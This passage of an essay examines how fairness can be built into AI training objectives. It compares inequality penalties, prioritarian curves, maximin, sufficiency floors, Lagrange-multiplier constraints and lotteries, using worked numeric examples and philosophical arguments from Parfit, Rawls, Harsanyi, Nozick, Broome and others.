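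A more practical reason to prefer an absolute measure in an AI objective is that the average and the penalty should be in the same units. If a designer switches from scoring utility out of 10 to scoring it out of 100, the average and the Gini term are both multiplied by ten, and Q still beats P when λ is above 0.48. If the penalty is the Gini coefficient instead, the threshold rises from 4.4 to 44, so the same λ could produce a different policy just because the designer changed the scale.

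Relative measures also need a meaningful zero, since they divide by the average. A reward model's scores don't have one. Adding 5 to all of them changes the Gini coefficient but not an absolute measure.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a welfare function that is absolute in this sense: if everyone gains the same amount, the score rises by exactly that amount. Pardeshi and colleagues write it as (1/q) × log(Σ wᵢe^(quᵢ)), where q is a negative number and the weights add up to 1. The function respects the Pareto principle for every negative q, so it never counts a gain as a loss. With equal weights and q = −0.1, P averages 9.1 and scores 8.64, while Q averages 8.8 and scores 8.78. The function in effect subtracts 0.46 from P for inequality and only 0.02 from Q.

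### Penalties in fair policy optimisation

Research on training systems to act fairly now treats these penalties as standard. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study a platform that shares out limited resources among many participants, such as taxi drivers. They allow any welfare function that meets four conditions:

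- It never falls when some participants gain and none lose.
- It is concave, meaning that mixing two outcomes scores at least as well as the same mix of their scores.
- It satisfies anonymity.
- If everyone has the same utility, it equals that utility.

Tu and colleagues also consider the average minus a constant λ times an inequality penalty. They state that this meets all four conditions if the penalty is convex, satisfies anonymity and is zero under perfect equality. They set no upper limit on λ, and without one the claim is wrong. As the examples above show, a Gini penalty with λ = 2 or a standard-deviation penalty with λ = 0.15 fails the first condition. The version in their summary table avoids this problem because it subtracts the average times the Gini coefficient, which is the Gini term with λ = 1.

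Their main theorem concerns interchangeable participants, who face the same options with the same effects. They prove that the platform can then ignore the fairness measure and maximise its own reward plus a multiple of the participants' plain average. Provided it doesn't favour anyone by name, the resulting policy is also the best one for every welfare function in the class, because the platform can always shuffle who gets which role, so that everyone expects the average. This argument doesn't use the first condition, so an overly heavy penalty does no harm here.

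The theorem implies that if the 100 people were interchangeable, the system could adopt P and draw lots for the ten bad places. Everyone would then have an expected utility of 9.1, so inequality in expected utility would be zero on any measure. Oddly, this lottery would score higher than Q on the penalised objective no matter how large λ was, even though ten people would still end up with 1. Real subgroups usually differ from everyone else in their needs or circumstances, so their roles can't be shuffled. Tu and colleagues leave populations with different types of people to future work.

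## The view that the worse off should count for more

Nagel imagined a parent of two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. *Equality or Priority* (Parfit, 1995) gave figures for a choice of this kind. In the city the healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10, and in the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and he called choosing the city an egalitarian decision. He allowed that a large enough benefit to the healthy child could outweigh this urgency.

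Parfit suspected that equality had little to do with the urgency of helping the disabled child, which would presumably be just as great if the child had no siblings. The underlying idea, which he named the priority view, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, while gaps between them don't matter in themselves. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. The priority view avoids the levelling-down objection because it implies that nothing improves when the better off lose and nobody gains.

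Parfit claims that an extra unit of utility matters less, morally, the more utility its recipient has. This goes beyond the diminishing marginal utility of money, and it has no exceptions because it isn't a generalisation about human psychology. It requires that a benefit's moral importance can differ from its size. Some sceptics doubt this, and Parfit answered that egalitarians must also distinguish the two, since they will sometimes prefer a smaller benefit for someone worse off.

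It also matters whether people count as worse off at a particular time or over their whole lives. Parfit describes a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, where everyone involved would prefer the holiday. The rich patients are worse off at the time but better off over their lives. Rawls and many others go by whole lives, which would be hard for an AI system that interacts with people for only a few minutes. Parfit sets the question aside by assuming that, in his examples, whoever is worse off at the time is also worse off over a lifetime.

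### Bending the scale before adding

To put the priority view into an objective, designers can apply a curve to each person's utility and then add up the results. The usual family of curves gives

Σ uᵢ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

or the sum of the logarithms of the utilities when ε is 1. The parameter ε is called inequality aversion. Engineers usually write it as α and call the family alpha fairness, as Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, do. A small gain for someone with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^ε. If Ann has half as much as Ben, her gains therefore get twice the weight of his when ε is 1 and four times the weight when ε is 2.

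The sums are hard to interpret, so economists convert them back into units of utility. The result, called the equally distributed equivalent, is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would give the same sum as the actual distribution.

| ε | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.10 | 8.80 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.68 | 8.79 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.94 | 8.78 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.26 | 8.75 | 6 |
| towards infinity | 1 | 7 | 6 |

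When ε is 0, the curve is a straight line and the objective is the plain sum of utilities, so P ranks above Q. When ε is 1, the objective adds the logarithms of utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the utilities. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after John Nash, who defended a rule of this kind for bargaining in 1950. Under this rule only proportional changes matter, and going from P to Q lowers the utility of each member of A by 10 per cent and multiplies that of each member of B by seven. The equally distributed equivalent is now the geometric mean, which is 10^0.9 × 1^0.1 = 7.94 for P and 9^0.9 × 7^0.1 = 8.78 for Q, so Q ranks higher. As ε grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person.

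Q beats P when ε is above about 0.39, so a fairly mild priority is enough to protect group B. Above about 1.76, even R beats P. But no value of ε puts R ahead of Q. Everyone has more under Q, and every curve in the family slopes upward, so each person adds more to the sum under Q than under R. This objective therefore can't violate the Pareto principle, as a heavy inequality penalty can.

Parfit says the priority view doesn't tell us how much priority to give, so we have to use our judgement. His examples suggest more than 0.39. In one, the world's population is split into two halves that don't know of each other, and Parfit thinks we may prefer everyone to be at 140 rather than half at 100 and half at 200. The geometric mean of 100 and 200 is 141.4, so Nash welfare is slightly higher in the unequal world, and ε has to exceed about 1.17 to reverse the ranking. In the example of the two children,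 the city is the better choice only if ε is above about 1.9.

The value of ε also determines how small a group the objective can protect. For Q to win, group B must make up a seventh of the population under the plain average, but only 5.1 per cent when ε is 1, 1.3 per cent when it is 2 and 0.24 per cent when it is 3. For any finite ε, a small enough group is still unprotected.

### The same ranking written as a penalty

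In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson turned the equally distributed equivalent into a measure of inequality:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent / average)

If ε is 1, the index for P is 1 − 7.94/9.1, or about 0.13. People could therefore give up 13 per cent of their total utility without lowering Nash welfare, if they shared the rest equally. The index for Q is only 0.003. The choice of ε is a value judgement. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) praises Atkinson for basing his measure on explicit judgements of this kind, which he attributed to a hypothetical independent judge.

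Rearranging the definition gives

equally distributed equivalent = average × (1 − Atkinson index)

So maximising the curved sum is the same as maximising the average minus a penalty, where the penalty is the average times the index. With ε at 1, the penalty is 1.16 for P and 0.02 for Q. If one designer holds the priority view, and another thinks inequality is bad in itself and uses this penalty, the two will agree on every choice between outcomes, at every value of ε. A trained system would therefore behave the same way whichever designer was right. The first rejects P because ten people have only 1, and the second because ninety people have so much more than those ten.

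Penalties on the standard deviation and the Gini term produce different choices from Nash welfare. Lumer points out in *How to Define ‘Prioritarianism’ and Distinguish It from (Moderate) Egalitarianism* that variance and the Gini measure treat people above the middle and people below it symmetrically. Compare a group with one person at 1 and four at 6 with a group that has one at 9 and four at 4. Both groups have an average of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and the same Gini term. Nash welfare clearly favours the second group, in which nobody is below 4, so it responds to the pattern that seems most like subgroup sacrifice, where a few people are far below everyone else.

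With a Gini penalty, people whom a decision doesn't affect can also change which choice is right. Say a system can raise Ann from 2 to 3 or Ben from 6 to 7.5, and 98 other people get nothing either way. With λ at 1, the system helps Ben if the others are all at 10, because he and Ann are then the two worst off and have almost the same weight. If the others are all at 4, Ben is the best off and the system helps Ann. Nash welfare favours Ann in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* discusses the condition that unaffected people should make no difference, which it calls separability. An egalitarian may well reject this condition, since egalitarians care about a person's position among others.

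### What the curve needs

Chen and colleagues apply the family to decisions such as who gets a mortgage or a job interview. If the number of places is fixed, the best policy is to choose the people whose selection would add the most to the sum. When ε is 1, someone who would go from 1 to 1.5 is chosen before someone who would go from 3 to 4, because the first gain is 50 per cent and the second is 33 per cent.

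In one of their scenarios, a loan would harm a third of a disadvantaged group, who would fail to repay it and face eviction. As ε rises, the share of the group that gets loans levels off at two thirds. A common fairness rule in machine learning requires equal approval rates for different groups. If lenders approved 80 per cent of people overall, some of the disadvantaged group would get loans that harm them under that rule.

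The curves only work for utilities above zero. Chen and colleagues note that designers can add a constant to everyone's utility if some are zero or negative, but the constant can change the decision. When ε is 0.5, Q beats P in the example. If we add 5 to every utility, P beats Q, because going from 6 to 12 is a much smaller proportional improvement than going from 1 to 7. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so ε means little when a designer applies it directly to them. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the ranking. With Kolm's function, which also adds up curved utilities, a change of scale can affect the ranking, but adding a constant can't.

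### Maximin and the difference principle

Parfit reads Rawls as an extreme supporter of priority for the worse off. Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which gives that group absolute priority. Rawls limited the principle in three ways. It applies only to the main institutions of society, which he calls the basic structure. It operates alongside principles that guarantee equal liberty and equality of opportunity. It also concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not the worst-off individual.

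Plain maximin treats a policy that gives all 100 people a utility of 7 as being as good as Q, although 90 people have 9 under Q. Rawls's more specific version, now usually called leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. Here the ten lowest places tie at 7, but the eleventh is 9 under Q and 7 under the alternative, so Q ranks higher. Parfit found three inconsistent answers in Rawls's book to whether extra benefits for the better off that don't harm the worst off make things worse, better or neither. He concluded that Rawls really favoured leximin, since people who don't know their own position might turn out to be better off.

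Harsanyi thought that absolute priority for the worst off led to terrible decisions. In his best-known example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi also imagined a very expensive treatment that would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person but deprive many gifted people of any higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

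Rawls accepted some implications of this kind. He thought that we treat the worse-off person merely as a means, which Kant forbade, if we pass them over because others would gain more. Harsanyi's reply, which seems right, was that denying someone a resource they never owned isn't using them, and that if it were, denying the healthy patient the antibiotic would be a worse case of using someone.

In 1974 Rawls defended maximin differently, saying it was "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence singularly inept. He argued that a health service also has to decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopeless ones. That decision may affect several hundred thousand people, and he asked how many people it takes before the principles of morality change.

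Harsanyi is right that his examples don't depend on numbers. But Rawls was also restricting the subject, to whole social systems and the prospects they offer a class of people, and there a tiny gain for the worst off at a ruinous cost to everyone else is probably rarer. Harsanyi himself thought the two theories would agree in most everyday situations. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals instead of a technical error about probability: Rawls was modelling autonomy and reciprocity, and Harsanyi impersonality. None of this helps a designer who wants to use maximin for an AI system that allocates drugs or loans case by case, because those are the decisions Rawls excluded. (Worst-group training, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, is the version of maximin common in machine learning.)

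A supporter of the priority view can accept Harsanyi's examples and keep ε finite, so that enough harm to others always outweighs a trivial gain to the worst off. A large ε can still come uncomfortably close to maximin. Suppose one person has 1 and 99 people have 10, and a policy would raise the one to 1.01 while cutting each of the others to 5. This policy lowers the objective's value when ε is 5 but raises it when ε is 6. If 160 people lost out instead of 99, the policy would lower the value at 6 as well.

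### Risks that fall on one person

A more recent objection applies even when ε is small. *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) describes a woman who will soon develop one of two impairments, with equal probability. One is very severe and would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time. The other is slight and would only limit how far she can walk with ease. She can take only one of two treatments, and must choose before anyone knows which impairment she will have. The first would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and the second would cure the slight one. She is indifferent between the two treatments.

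Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing for her, and considering her alone, could reasonably be indifferent too. On the priority view, the stranger must choose the first treatment, because a benefit matters more if she turns out to be badly off. In some cases the stranger must do so even though she would prefer the second. For example, if the first treatment would raise her utility from 2 to 4 and the second from 6 to 10, the second has twice the expected benefit, but the expected logarithm of her utility is higher with the first.

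Now suppose there are many such people, and half will certainly develop one impairment and half the other. Nearly everyone agrees that treating the very severe impairment is better, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey evidence for this. They conclude that we should show more concern for the worse off when different people's interests conflict than when one person faces a risk, but the priority view applies the same weights in both cases.

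The Atkinson penalty and the curved sum rank outcomes the same way, but they lead to different choices here. With only one person there is no inequality, so the average minus the penalty is her utility. A system maximising the expected value of that quantity would choose the second treatment, while one maximising the expected sum of logarithms would choose the first. So it matters in practice whether a designer applies the curve before or after averaging over chance.

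Harsanyi's theorem implies that a priority view that keeps the expected utility axioms for society must violate the Pareto principle for lotteries in at least one case. Here, the violation occurs in a case that affects only one person.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that choosing the first treatment isn't counterintuitive, because it protects her from the possibility of a life spent almost entirely in bed. One can think this more important than her own slight preference. He adds that Otsuka and Voorhoeve have survey evidence about groups but none for their judgement about the single patient.

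Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gives a more ambitious reply. Of two strangers, Tom and Ted, one is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the one at 10 to 20, or the one at 80 to 91. The second option gives each of them a slightly better prospect, an expected gain of 5.5 instead of 5. Otsuka agrees that we should still help whoever is at 10. Parfit then removes Ted, so that Tom alone is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Nothing has changed from Tom's point of view. If he turns out to be at 10 and we chose the option that helps only someone at 80, he can make the same complaint as before, so it's hard to see why the complaint should count only when Ted is there.

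Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, answers that we can justifiably go by expected utility when it is all we have. With Tom and Ted, we also know that one of them is certain to be badly off and that their claims compete. He also considers a version of the priority view that applies the curve to people's expected utilities instead of their actual ones. He thinks this version gives the right answer for the single patient, but it favours giving the benefit to whichever of Tom and Ted is already at 80. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, argue that egalitarians who care only about how unequal the outcomes are can't fully explain the shift between one person and many either.

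Otsuka and Voorhoeve disagree with Parfit less than they seem to. They set aside how everyone else fares, and they accept that if most people are better off than Tom, this may be a reason to help him in case he is at 10. Parfit stipulates that nobody can ask Tom what he wants, but an AI system advising a single patient usually can ask. If it had been trained to maximise the sum of logarithms, it would steer some patients away from treatments they would choose for themselves, even though nobody else's welfare was at stake.

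## The view that some losses should be ruled out whatever the gain

Inequality penalties and curves both weigh group B's losses against group A's gains. Designers can give the losses more weight by raising λ or ε, but a large enough gain to group A may still outweigh them. Some philosophers think that any option that imposes certain losses should be ruled out, however much others would gain.

The best-known defence of such limits is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which begins by claiming that people's rights forbid any other person or group to treat them in certain ways. Nozick called these limits side constraints. Suppose Ann can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing Ben, who has done nothing wrong. If her goal were to minimise murders, she should kill him. Nozick's constraint forbids it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's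 Political Philosophy* explains, because it limits what each person may do rather than setting a target for the total amount of killing.

Like Rawls, Nozick argued from the separateness of persons. He thought that one person's loss can't be balanced against another's gain, so nobody may impose the loss. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that even if it is harder to justify imposing a loss on one person for other people's sake, it doesn't follow that no gain could ever justify it. Nozick left open whether the constraints against imposing such losses still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

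His constraints also do not reliably protect group B. He rejected sacrifices for any social goal, including a fairer distribution. A constraint against imposing losses forbids replacing Q with P, which takes six units from each member of B, but it also forbids replacing P with Q, which takes one unit from each member of A. A rule that nobody may fall below their starting point therefore protects whichever policy is already in place.

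In one chapter Nozick relaxes the rule, allowing people to infringe someone's rights without consent if they compensate that person in full. If the 100 people start from Q, the system could then adopt P, provided A's members hand over enough to bring B back to 7. If people could transfer utility without loss, A would still end up with about 9.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick also says such a scheme uses people as means, and that he returns to the stricter rule later in the book.

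### Enough for everyone

A fixed floor avoids the problem of the starting point. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that morality requires each person to have enough, and that once everyone has enough, it doesn't matter whether some have more than others. Philosophers call such views sufficientarian. The floor of 5 that ruled out P earlier is a simple example of a sufficientarian rule.

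*How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (Widerquist, 2010) retells Roger Crisp's argument for a floor, in which society can either relieve the pain of a few badly off people or give one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people. If a chocolate for a rich person has any fixed weight, however small, enough chocolates will outweigh the pain relief. In Crisp's figures, pain relief takes ten people from 1 to 51, and a chocolate takes a rich person from 98 to 99. A system that adds up curved utilities with ε = 2 will choose the chocolates once there are more than about 95,000 rich people. Crisp thinks choosing the chocolates is unreasonable, and that such benefits to people who are already well off should get no weight.

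### What it takes to outbid each objective

Large gains can outbid a penalty just as large numbers can. Write a for the utility of each member of A and b for that of each member of B. While A is ahead, the average minus a penalty on the gap is

0.9a + 0.1b − λ(a − b) = (0.9 − λ)a + (0.1 + λ)b

At λ = 0.5, a one-unit gain for everyone in A adds 0.4 to the objective, and the same gain for everyone in B adds 0.6. Q scores 7.8 and P scores 4.6, but a policy that gives A 19 and B 1 scores 8.2, so the system would choose it over Q. At λ = 0.8, A must get more than 63 before the system will choose a policy that leaves B at 1. At λ = 0.9, A's utility drops out of the objective, so no gain to A can make up for a loss to B. But a gain for A alone then adds nothing to the objective, and when λ is above 0.9, such a gain lowers the objective. So no value of λ both blocks every such trade and respects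 the Pareto principle.

The table shows the results of the same test for the other objectives. For each one, it gives the utility that A's members must exceed for a policy that leaves B at 1 to beat Q, and how far B's utility can fall in exchange for a gain to A, however large.

| Objective | A must have more than | How low B can go |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.7 | any level |
| Standard deviation penalty, λ = 0.1 | 9.9 | any level |
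| Gap penalty, λ = 0.1 | 10.5 | any level |
| Gap penalty, λ = 0.5 | 18 | any level |
| Gini penalty, λ = 1 | 10.4 | any level |
| Worst off of sixteen random people | 35.4 | any level |
| Kolm's function, q = −0.1 | 10.2 | above −14.2 |
| Nash welfare (ε = 1) | 11.2 | above 0 |
| ε = 2 | 63 | above 0.875 |
| ε = 3 | no gain is enough | above 2.76 |
| Maximin | no gain is enough | not below 7 |

The Pareto principle limits λ to roughly 0.1 for the standard deviation, 0.1 for the gap and 1 for the Gini term. With these penalties, P would match or beat Q if it gave A's members just 10.5 units instead of 10.

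When ε is above 1, the curves rule out some losses to B however much A gains. At ε = 1, every doubling of A's utility adds the same amount to the sum, so enough doublings make up for any loss that leaves B above zero. At ε = 2, the system in effect minimises the average of 1/u. For Q this is 0.9/9 + 0.1/7, or about 0.114. If A's utility became enormous, A's term would shrink towards zero, leaving about 0.1/b, where b is B's utility. This is below 0.114 only if b is above 0.875, so no gain to A can justify pushing B any lower than that.

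This built-in floor is low, and it is even lower for a smaller group. If B had only one member out of 100, the floor would fall from 0.875 to about 0.09. By contrast, a constraint that nobody may fall below 5 gives each person the same protection whether the group has one member or ten.

Outweighing a loss also requires that a large enough gain is possible. If nobody's utility can exceed 10, a gap penalty with λ = 0.24 keeps B's above 5 whenever Q is available, and the designer doesn't need a constraint. The danger is greater when the score has no maximum, as with profit or the output of a typical reward model.

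### Lagrange multipliers

Training usually adjusts a system's policy in many small steps, so a designer can't delete an unacceptable policy from a list of options. One common way to impose a floor is to penalise the system for falling below it and adjust the penalty until the system meets the floor.

Suppose the system can choose any b from 1 upwards, with a = 10 − (b − 1)²/36, a curve that passes through both P and Q. The average is highest when B has 3. With a floor of 5, the best permitted policy gives B exactly 5 and A about 9.56. The system would choose the same policy without the floor if the designer added 0.1 × b to the average. The number 0.1 is the floor's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the average falls as the floor rises. A gap penalty with λ at about 0.08 leads to the same policy.

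Now suppose that helping B takes twice as much from A as before, so that a = 10 − (b − 1)²/18. If the designer keeps adding 0.1 × b, the system leaves B at 3, well below the floor of 5. To enforce the same floor, the right multiplier is now 0.3 and the right λ is about 0.21.

With a constraint, the algorithm sets the multiplier during training. The multiplier starts at zero, and after each step the algorithm adds a small multiple of 5 − b, without letting the multiplier go below zero. The multiplier therefore rises while B is below the floor and falls when B is above it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant.

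They tested both methods on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The moving multiplier came that close for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy was 84 per cent, against 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, and the test did not involve anyone's welfare. In another example, finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, while the constrained method needs only one.

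A penalty with the right multiplier is guaranteed to have the same optimum as a constraint only when the problem is convex, which here means roughly that the system can match or beat any mixture of two achievable results. Suppose instead that there are only three policies. P gives A 10 and B 1, the second gives A 8.8 and B 5, and the third gives A 8 and B 9. If B must get at least 5, the second policy is best, with an average of 8.42. But no bonus on B's utility makes the system choose it. If the bonus is below 0.125 per unit, the system chooses P and breaks the floor. If it is higher, the system chooses the third policy, and the average drops to 8.10. A gap penalty does no better. An equal mixture of P and the third policy would give A 9 and B 5, so the second policy can never have the highest weighted sum.

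Moving multipliers can also fail on such problems. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example in which no fixed penalty finds the constrained optimum and the ordinary multiplier updates never converge. A damped version of the updates found the optimum at every constraint level they tried. Large neural networks are rarely convex, so designers can't assume that either method has worked and have to check how group B fares. This includes checking new cases, since a system that meets the floor on its training data may miss it elsewhere.

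### When the floor is out of reach

If the floor is 7.5, none of P, Q and R meets it, so the multiplier keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues consider this growth a useful warning sign, but the designer still has to choose a policy.

One answer is to maximise the number of people who have enough. P and Q each leave ten people short, so they tie, and the average then favours P. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, describes a related objection to Frankfurt's view, which is that it counts a small benefit that lifts someone over the line for more than a large benefit to someone further down. Most sufficientarians now aim for everyone to have enough, or as close to enough as possible. Adding up how far each person falls short of 7.5 gives 65 for P, 5 for Q and 150 for R, so the system chooses Q.

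### Above the floor and just below it

People above the floor can still lose out unfairly. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism*, discusses Paula Casal's example of a hospital where every patient has enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital is given luxuries, including delicious meals and the best films, and its administrators arbitrarily give them all to a few patients. This seems unfair, but Frankfurt's view gives no reason to object. Similarly, a policy that gives A 9.3 and B 5 satisfies a floor of 5, and its average of 8.87 is higher than Q's 8.80. The system would therefore choose it over Q, taking two units from each member of B to give each member of A 0.3.

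Some sufficientarians accept this indifference, provided the floor is high enough for people to be free from duress. Liam Shields instead proposes that our reasons for benefiting people change at the threshold but don't disappear. A designer can follow Shields by having the system choose, from the policies that meet the floor, the one with the highest Nash welfare rather than the highest average. The system then prefers Q. This reply seems better because any floor a designer picks is partly a guess, and people just above it may still need protection.

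A harder objection is that a strict floor can require enormous sacrifices for tiny gains. In Knight's example, where 100 is enough, sufficientarians must prefer two people at 100 to one at 200 and another at 99, even if billions of people could be at 200. The same happens in the example with a floor of 7.1 and a fourth policy that gives everyone exactly 7.1. The system rejects Q in favour of the fourth policy, which takes 1.9 units from each of 90 people so that ten others gain 0.1 each, a total loss of 171 for a total gain of 1.

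Widerquist argues that such sacrifices would add up until nobody had anything above the minimum. Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour is a trivial inconvenience, and it saves a few people from death or serious injury. If no amount of inconvenience can outweigh that, we must keep lowering the limit until the roads are completely safe, cars are gone, or the damage to the economy pushes more people below the minimum than the lower limit saves. Treating rare diseases would use up whatever money was left.

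Crisp could reply that trivial benefits below the threshold don't have absolute priority. Knight answers that a minute increase could still turn a trivial benefit into a non-trivial one, changing its weight from almost nothing to more than any gain above the threshold. Casal and Yitzhak Benbaji suggest using several thresholds, but Widerquist thinks the highest would become the new ceiling. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, also describes a weaker view on which priority declines smoothly to zero as people approach the threshold. Knight would keep the threshold but give it extra weight instead of absolute priority. He thinks we may build a more pleasant airport terminal for ten million passengers a year even if a handful of construction workers suffer serious injuries. Under both the declining-priority view and Knight's, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a loss below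 the threshold.

Widerquist's argument is strongest against a floor for a whole society. A lender or a hospital that puts a floor into one system risks only what that system controls, and the multiplier shows how fast the average falls as the floor rises. On the original curve, the rate is 0.1 per unit when the floor is 5 and 0.3 when it is 9. A designer who finds this loss too large can lower the floor, but other people can see that change and object to it. Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty weight also relaxes a requirement, but can pass for routine tuning.

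## Whether a single score can express fairness

Training needs a score, so a designer who wants a floor, a curve or any other kind of fairness has to express it as one. Some philosophers think this is always possible. In 1993 James Dreier gave a simple recipe for restating any moral theory as a theory about maximising good outcomes. The recipe is to count every feature of an action that matters in the theory as one of the action's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore and others have made similar claims, and philosophers call the procedure consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that an outcome here means everything that would be true if the person acted, including the act itself.

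### Views that no ranking reproduces

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argued that the recipe fails for some theories. On his definition, it works for a theory if there is exactly one ranking of outcomes such that, in every choice, the theory permits the top-ranked options and forbids the rest. He proves that this holds only when the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: what is permitted doesn't depend on who is choosing.
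- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permitted.
- Dominance: if a theory permits one option and forbids another when both are available, it forbids the second whenever the first is available.

Nozick's side constraints are not agent-neutral, since each person must not kill even if others will then kill more people. Two people therefore can't share a ranking of outcomes, but this matters less to a designer, whose score only has to guide one system. A similar problem arises over time, however. If the score subtracts a fixed amount for each violation the system commits, the system will commit one now to avoid committing two later. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* notes that defenders of consequentializing therefore let value depend on the time as well as the agent.

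A strict ban can break the condition about dilemmas. A ban with a floor of 7.5 forbids all three options, P, Q and R, but any ranking of them puts at least one at the top.

Brown's example of a theory that breaks dominance permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the highest available total. If the totals are 120, 100 and 80, it forbids the 80. If they are 100, 80 and 60, it permits the 80, even though the 100 is available in both cases. Some fairness rules also depend on which options are available. When Peitler and Schlag scale utilities to the available options, adding much worse options reverses the choice between the toys and the cure. No fixed score can reproduce this reversal, though that may be a reason to distrust the rule.

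Even when a ranking exists, one number may not capture it. Dreier's recipe gives violating an absolute ban a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. A finite penalty can't do this if the possible gains have no limit. An infinite penalty makes a 1 per cent risk of a violation as bad as a guaranteed violation, so a system that can't eliminate the risk has no reason to reduce it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences need a two-part reward in which the second part matters only if the first is tied. They show that optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of policies for ordinary rewards, while optimal policies under constraints don't.

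### Tossing a coin for a kidney

Diamond (1967) raised a different difficulty in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) illustrate it in *Fairness and risk attitudes* with an example about a kidney. Suppose Ann and Ben need the kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. A doctor can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

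| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann gets the kidney | Ben gets the kidney |
| Choose Ann outright | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". But a score that depends only on who ends up with what can't rank the toss higher. If the kidney is worth 10, the possible outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 10). By anonymity both outcomes get the same score, s, so the expected score of the toss is also s. Adding an inequality penalty doesn't change this. The Gini term is 2.5 in both outcomes, so choosing Ann, choosing Ben and tossing the coin all score 5 − 2.5λ.

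*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a rule that does randomise. It gives each person an equal chance of being picked, then carries out the policy that is best for the person picked. This rule is much less attractive in the example of the 100 people, because an equal chance of being picked gives a small group very little protection. The rule would choose P nine times out of ten, leaving each member of B with an expected utility of 1.6.

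John Broome has a well-known explanation of why the toss is fair. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome thinks fairness is about claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because we owe it to them. Not every need creates a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner, for example, has no claim on most other people's onions. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so Ann and Ben should be treated equally. Giving the kidney to nobody would be perfectly fair, and a toss is only second best because it gives them equal chances but unequal results.

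Broome doesn't recommend this, because he weighs fairness against other goods, and here the benefit of a transplant is far greater. In less serious cases, fairness might matter more. Piller imagines siblings who want different family outings and would rather stay at home than let a lottery decide. On Broome's theory, their complaint that the lottery is unfair is valid.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies Broome's theory to systems that allocate scarce goods, and recommends lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better chances. It adds that predictions of who deserves or needs a good are uncertain and may be systematically skewed. A system that always prefers an applicant scored 0.71 to one scored 0.70 treats a rough guess as a fact. This second argument seems strong even if chances have no value in themselves. In *Against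 Fair Chances*, Eyal argues that fairness doesn't apply directly to risks and prospects, and that making them equal has no worth in itself. If he is right, a score doesn't need to distinguish the toss from choosing Ann.

### Putting the chance into the outcome

Broome's reply to Diamond follows Dreier's method. Getting a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, so the two can have different scores. If the fairness of the procedure is worth one unit, the toss scores s + 1 whichever way the coin lands.

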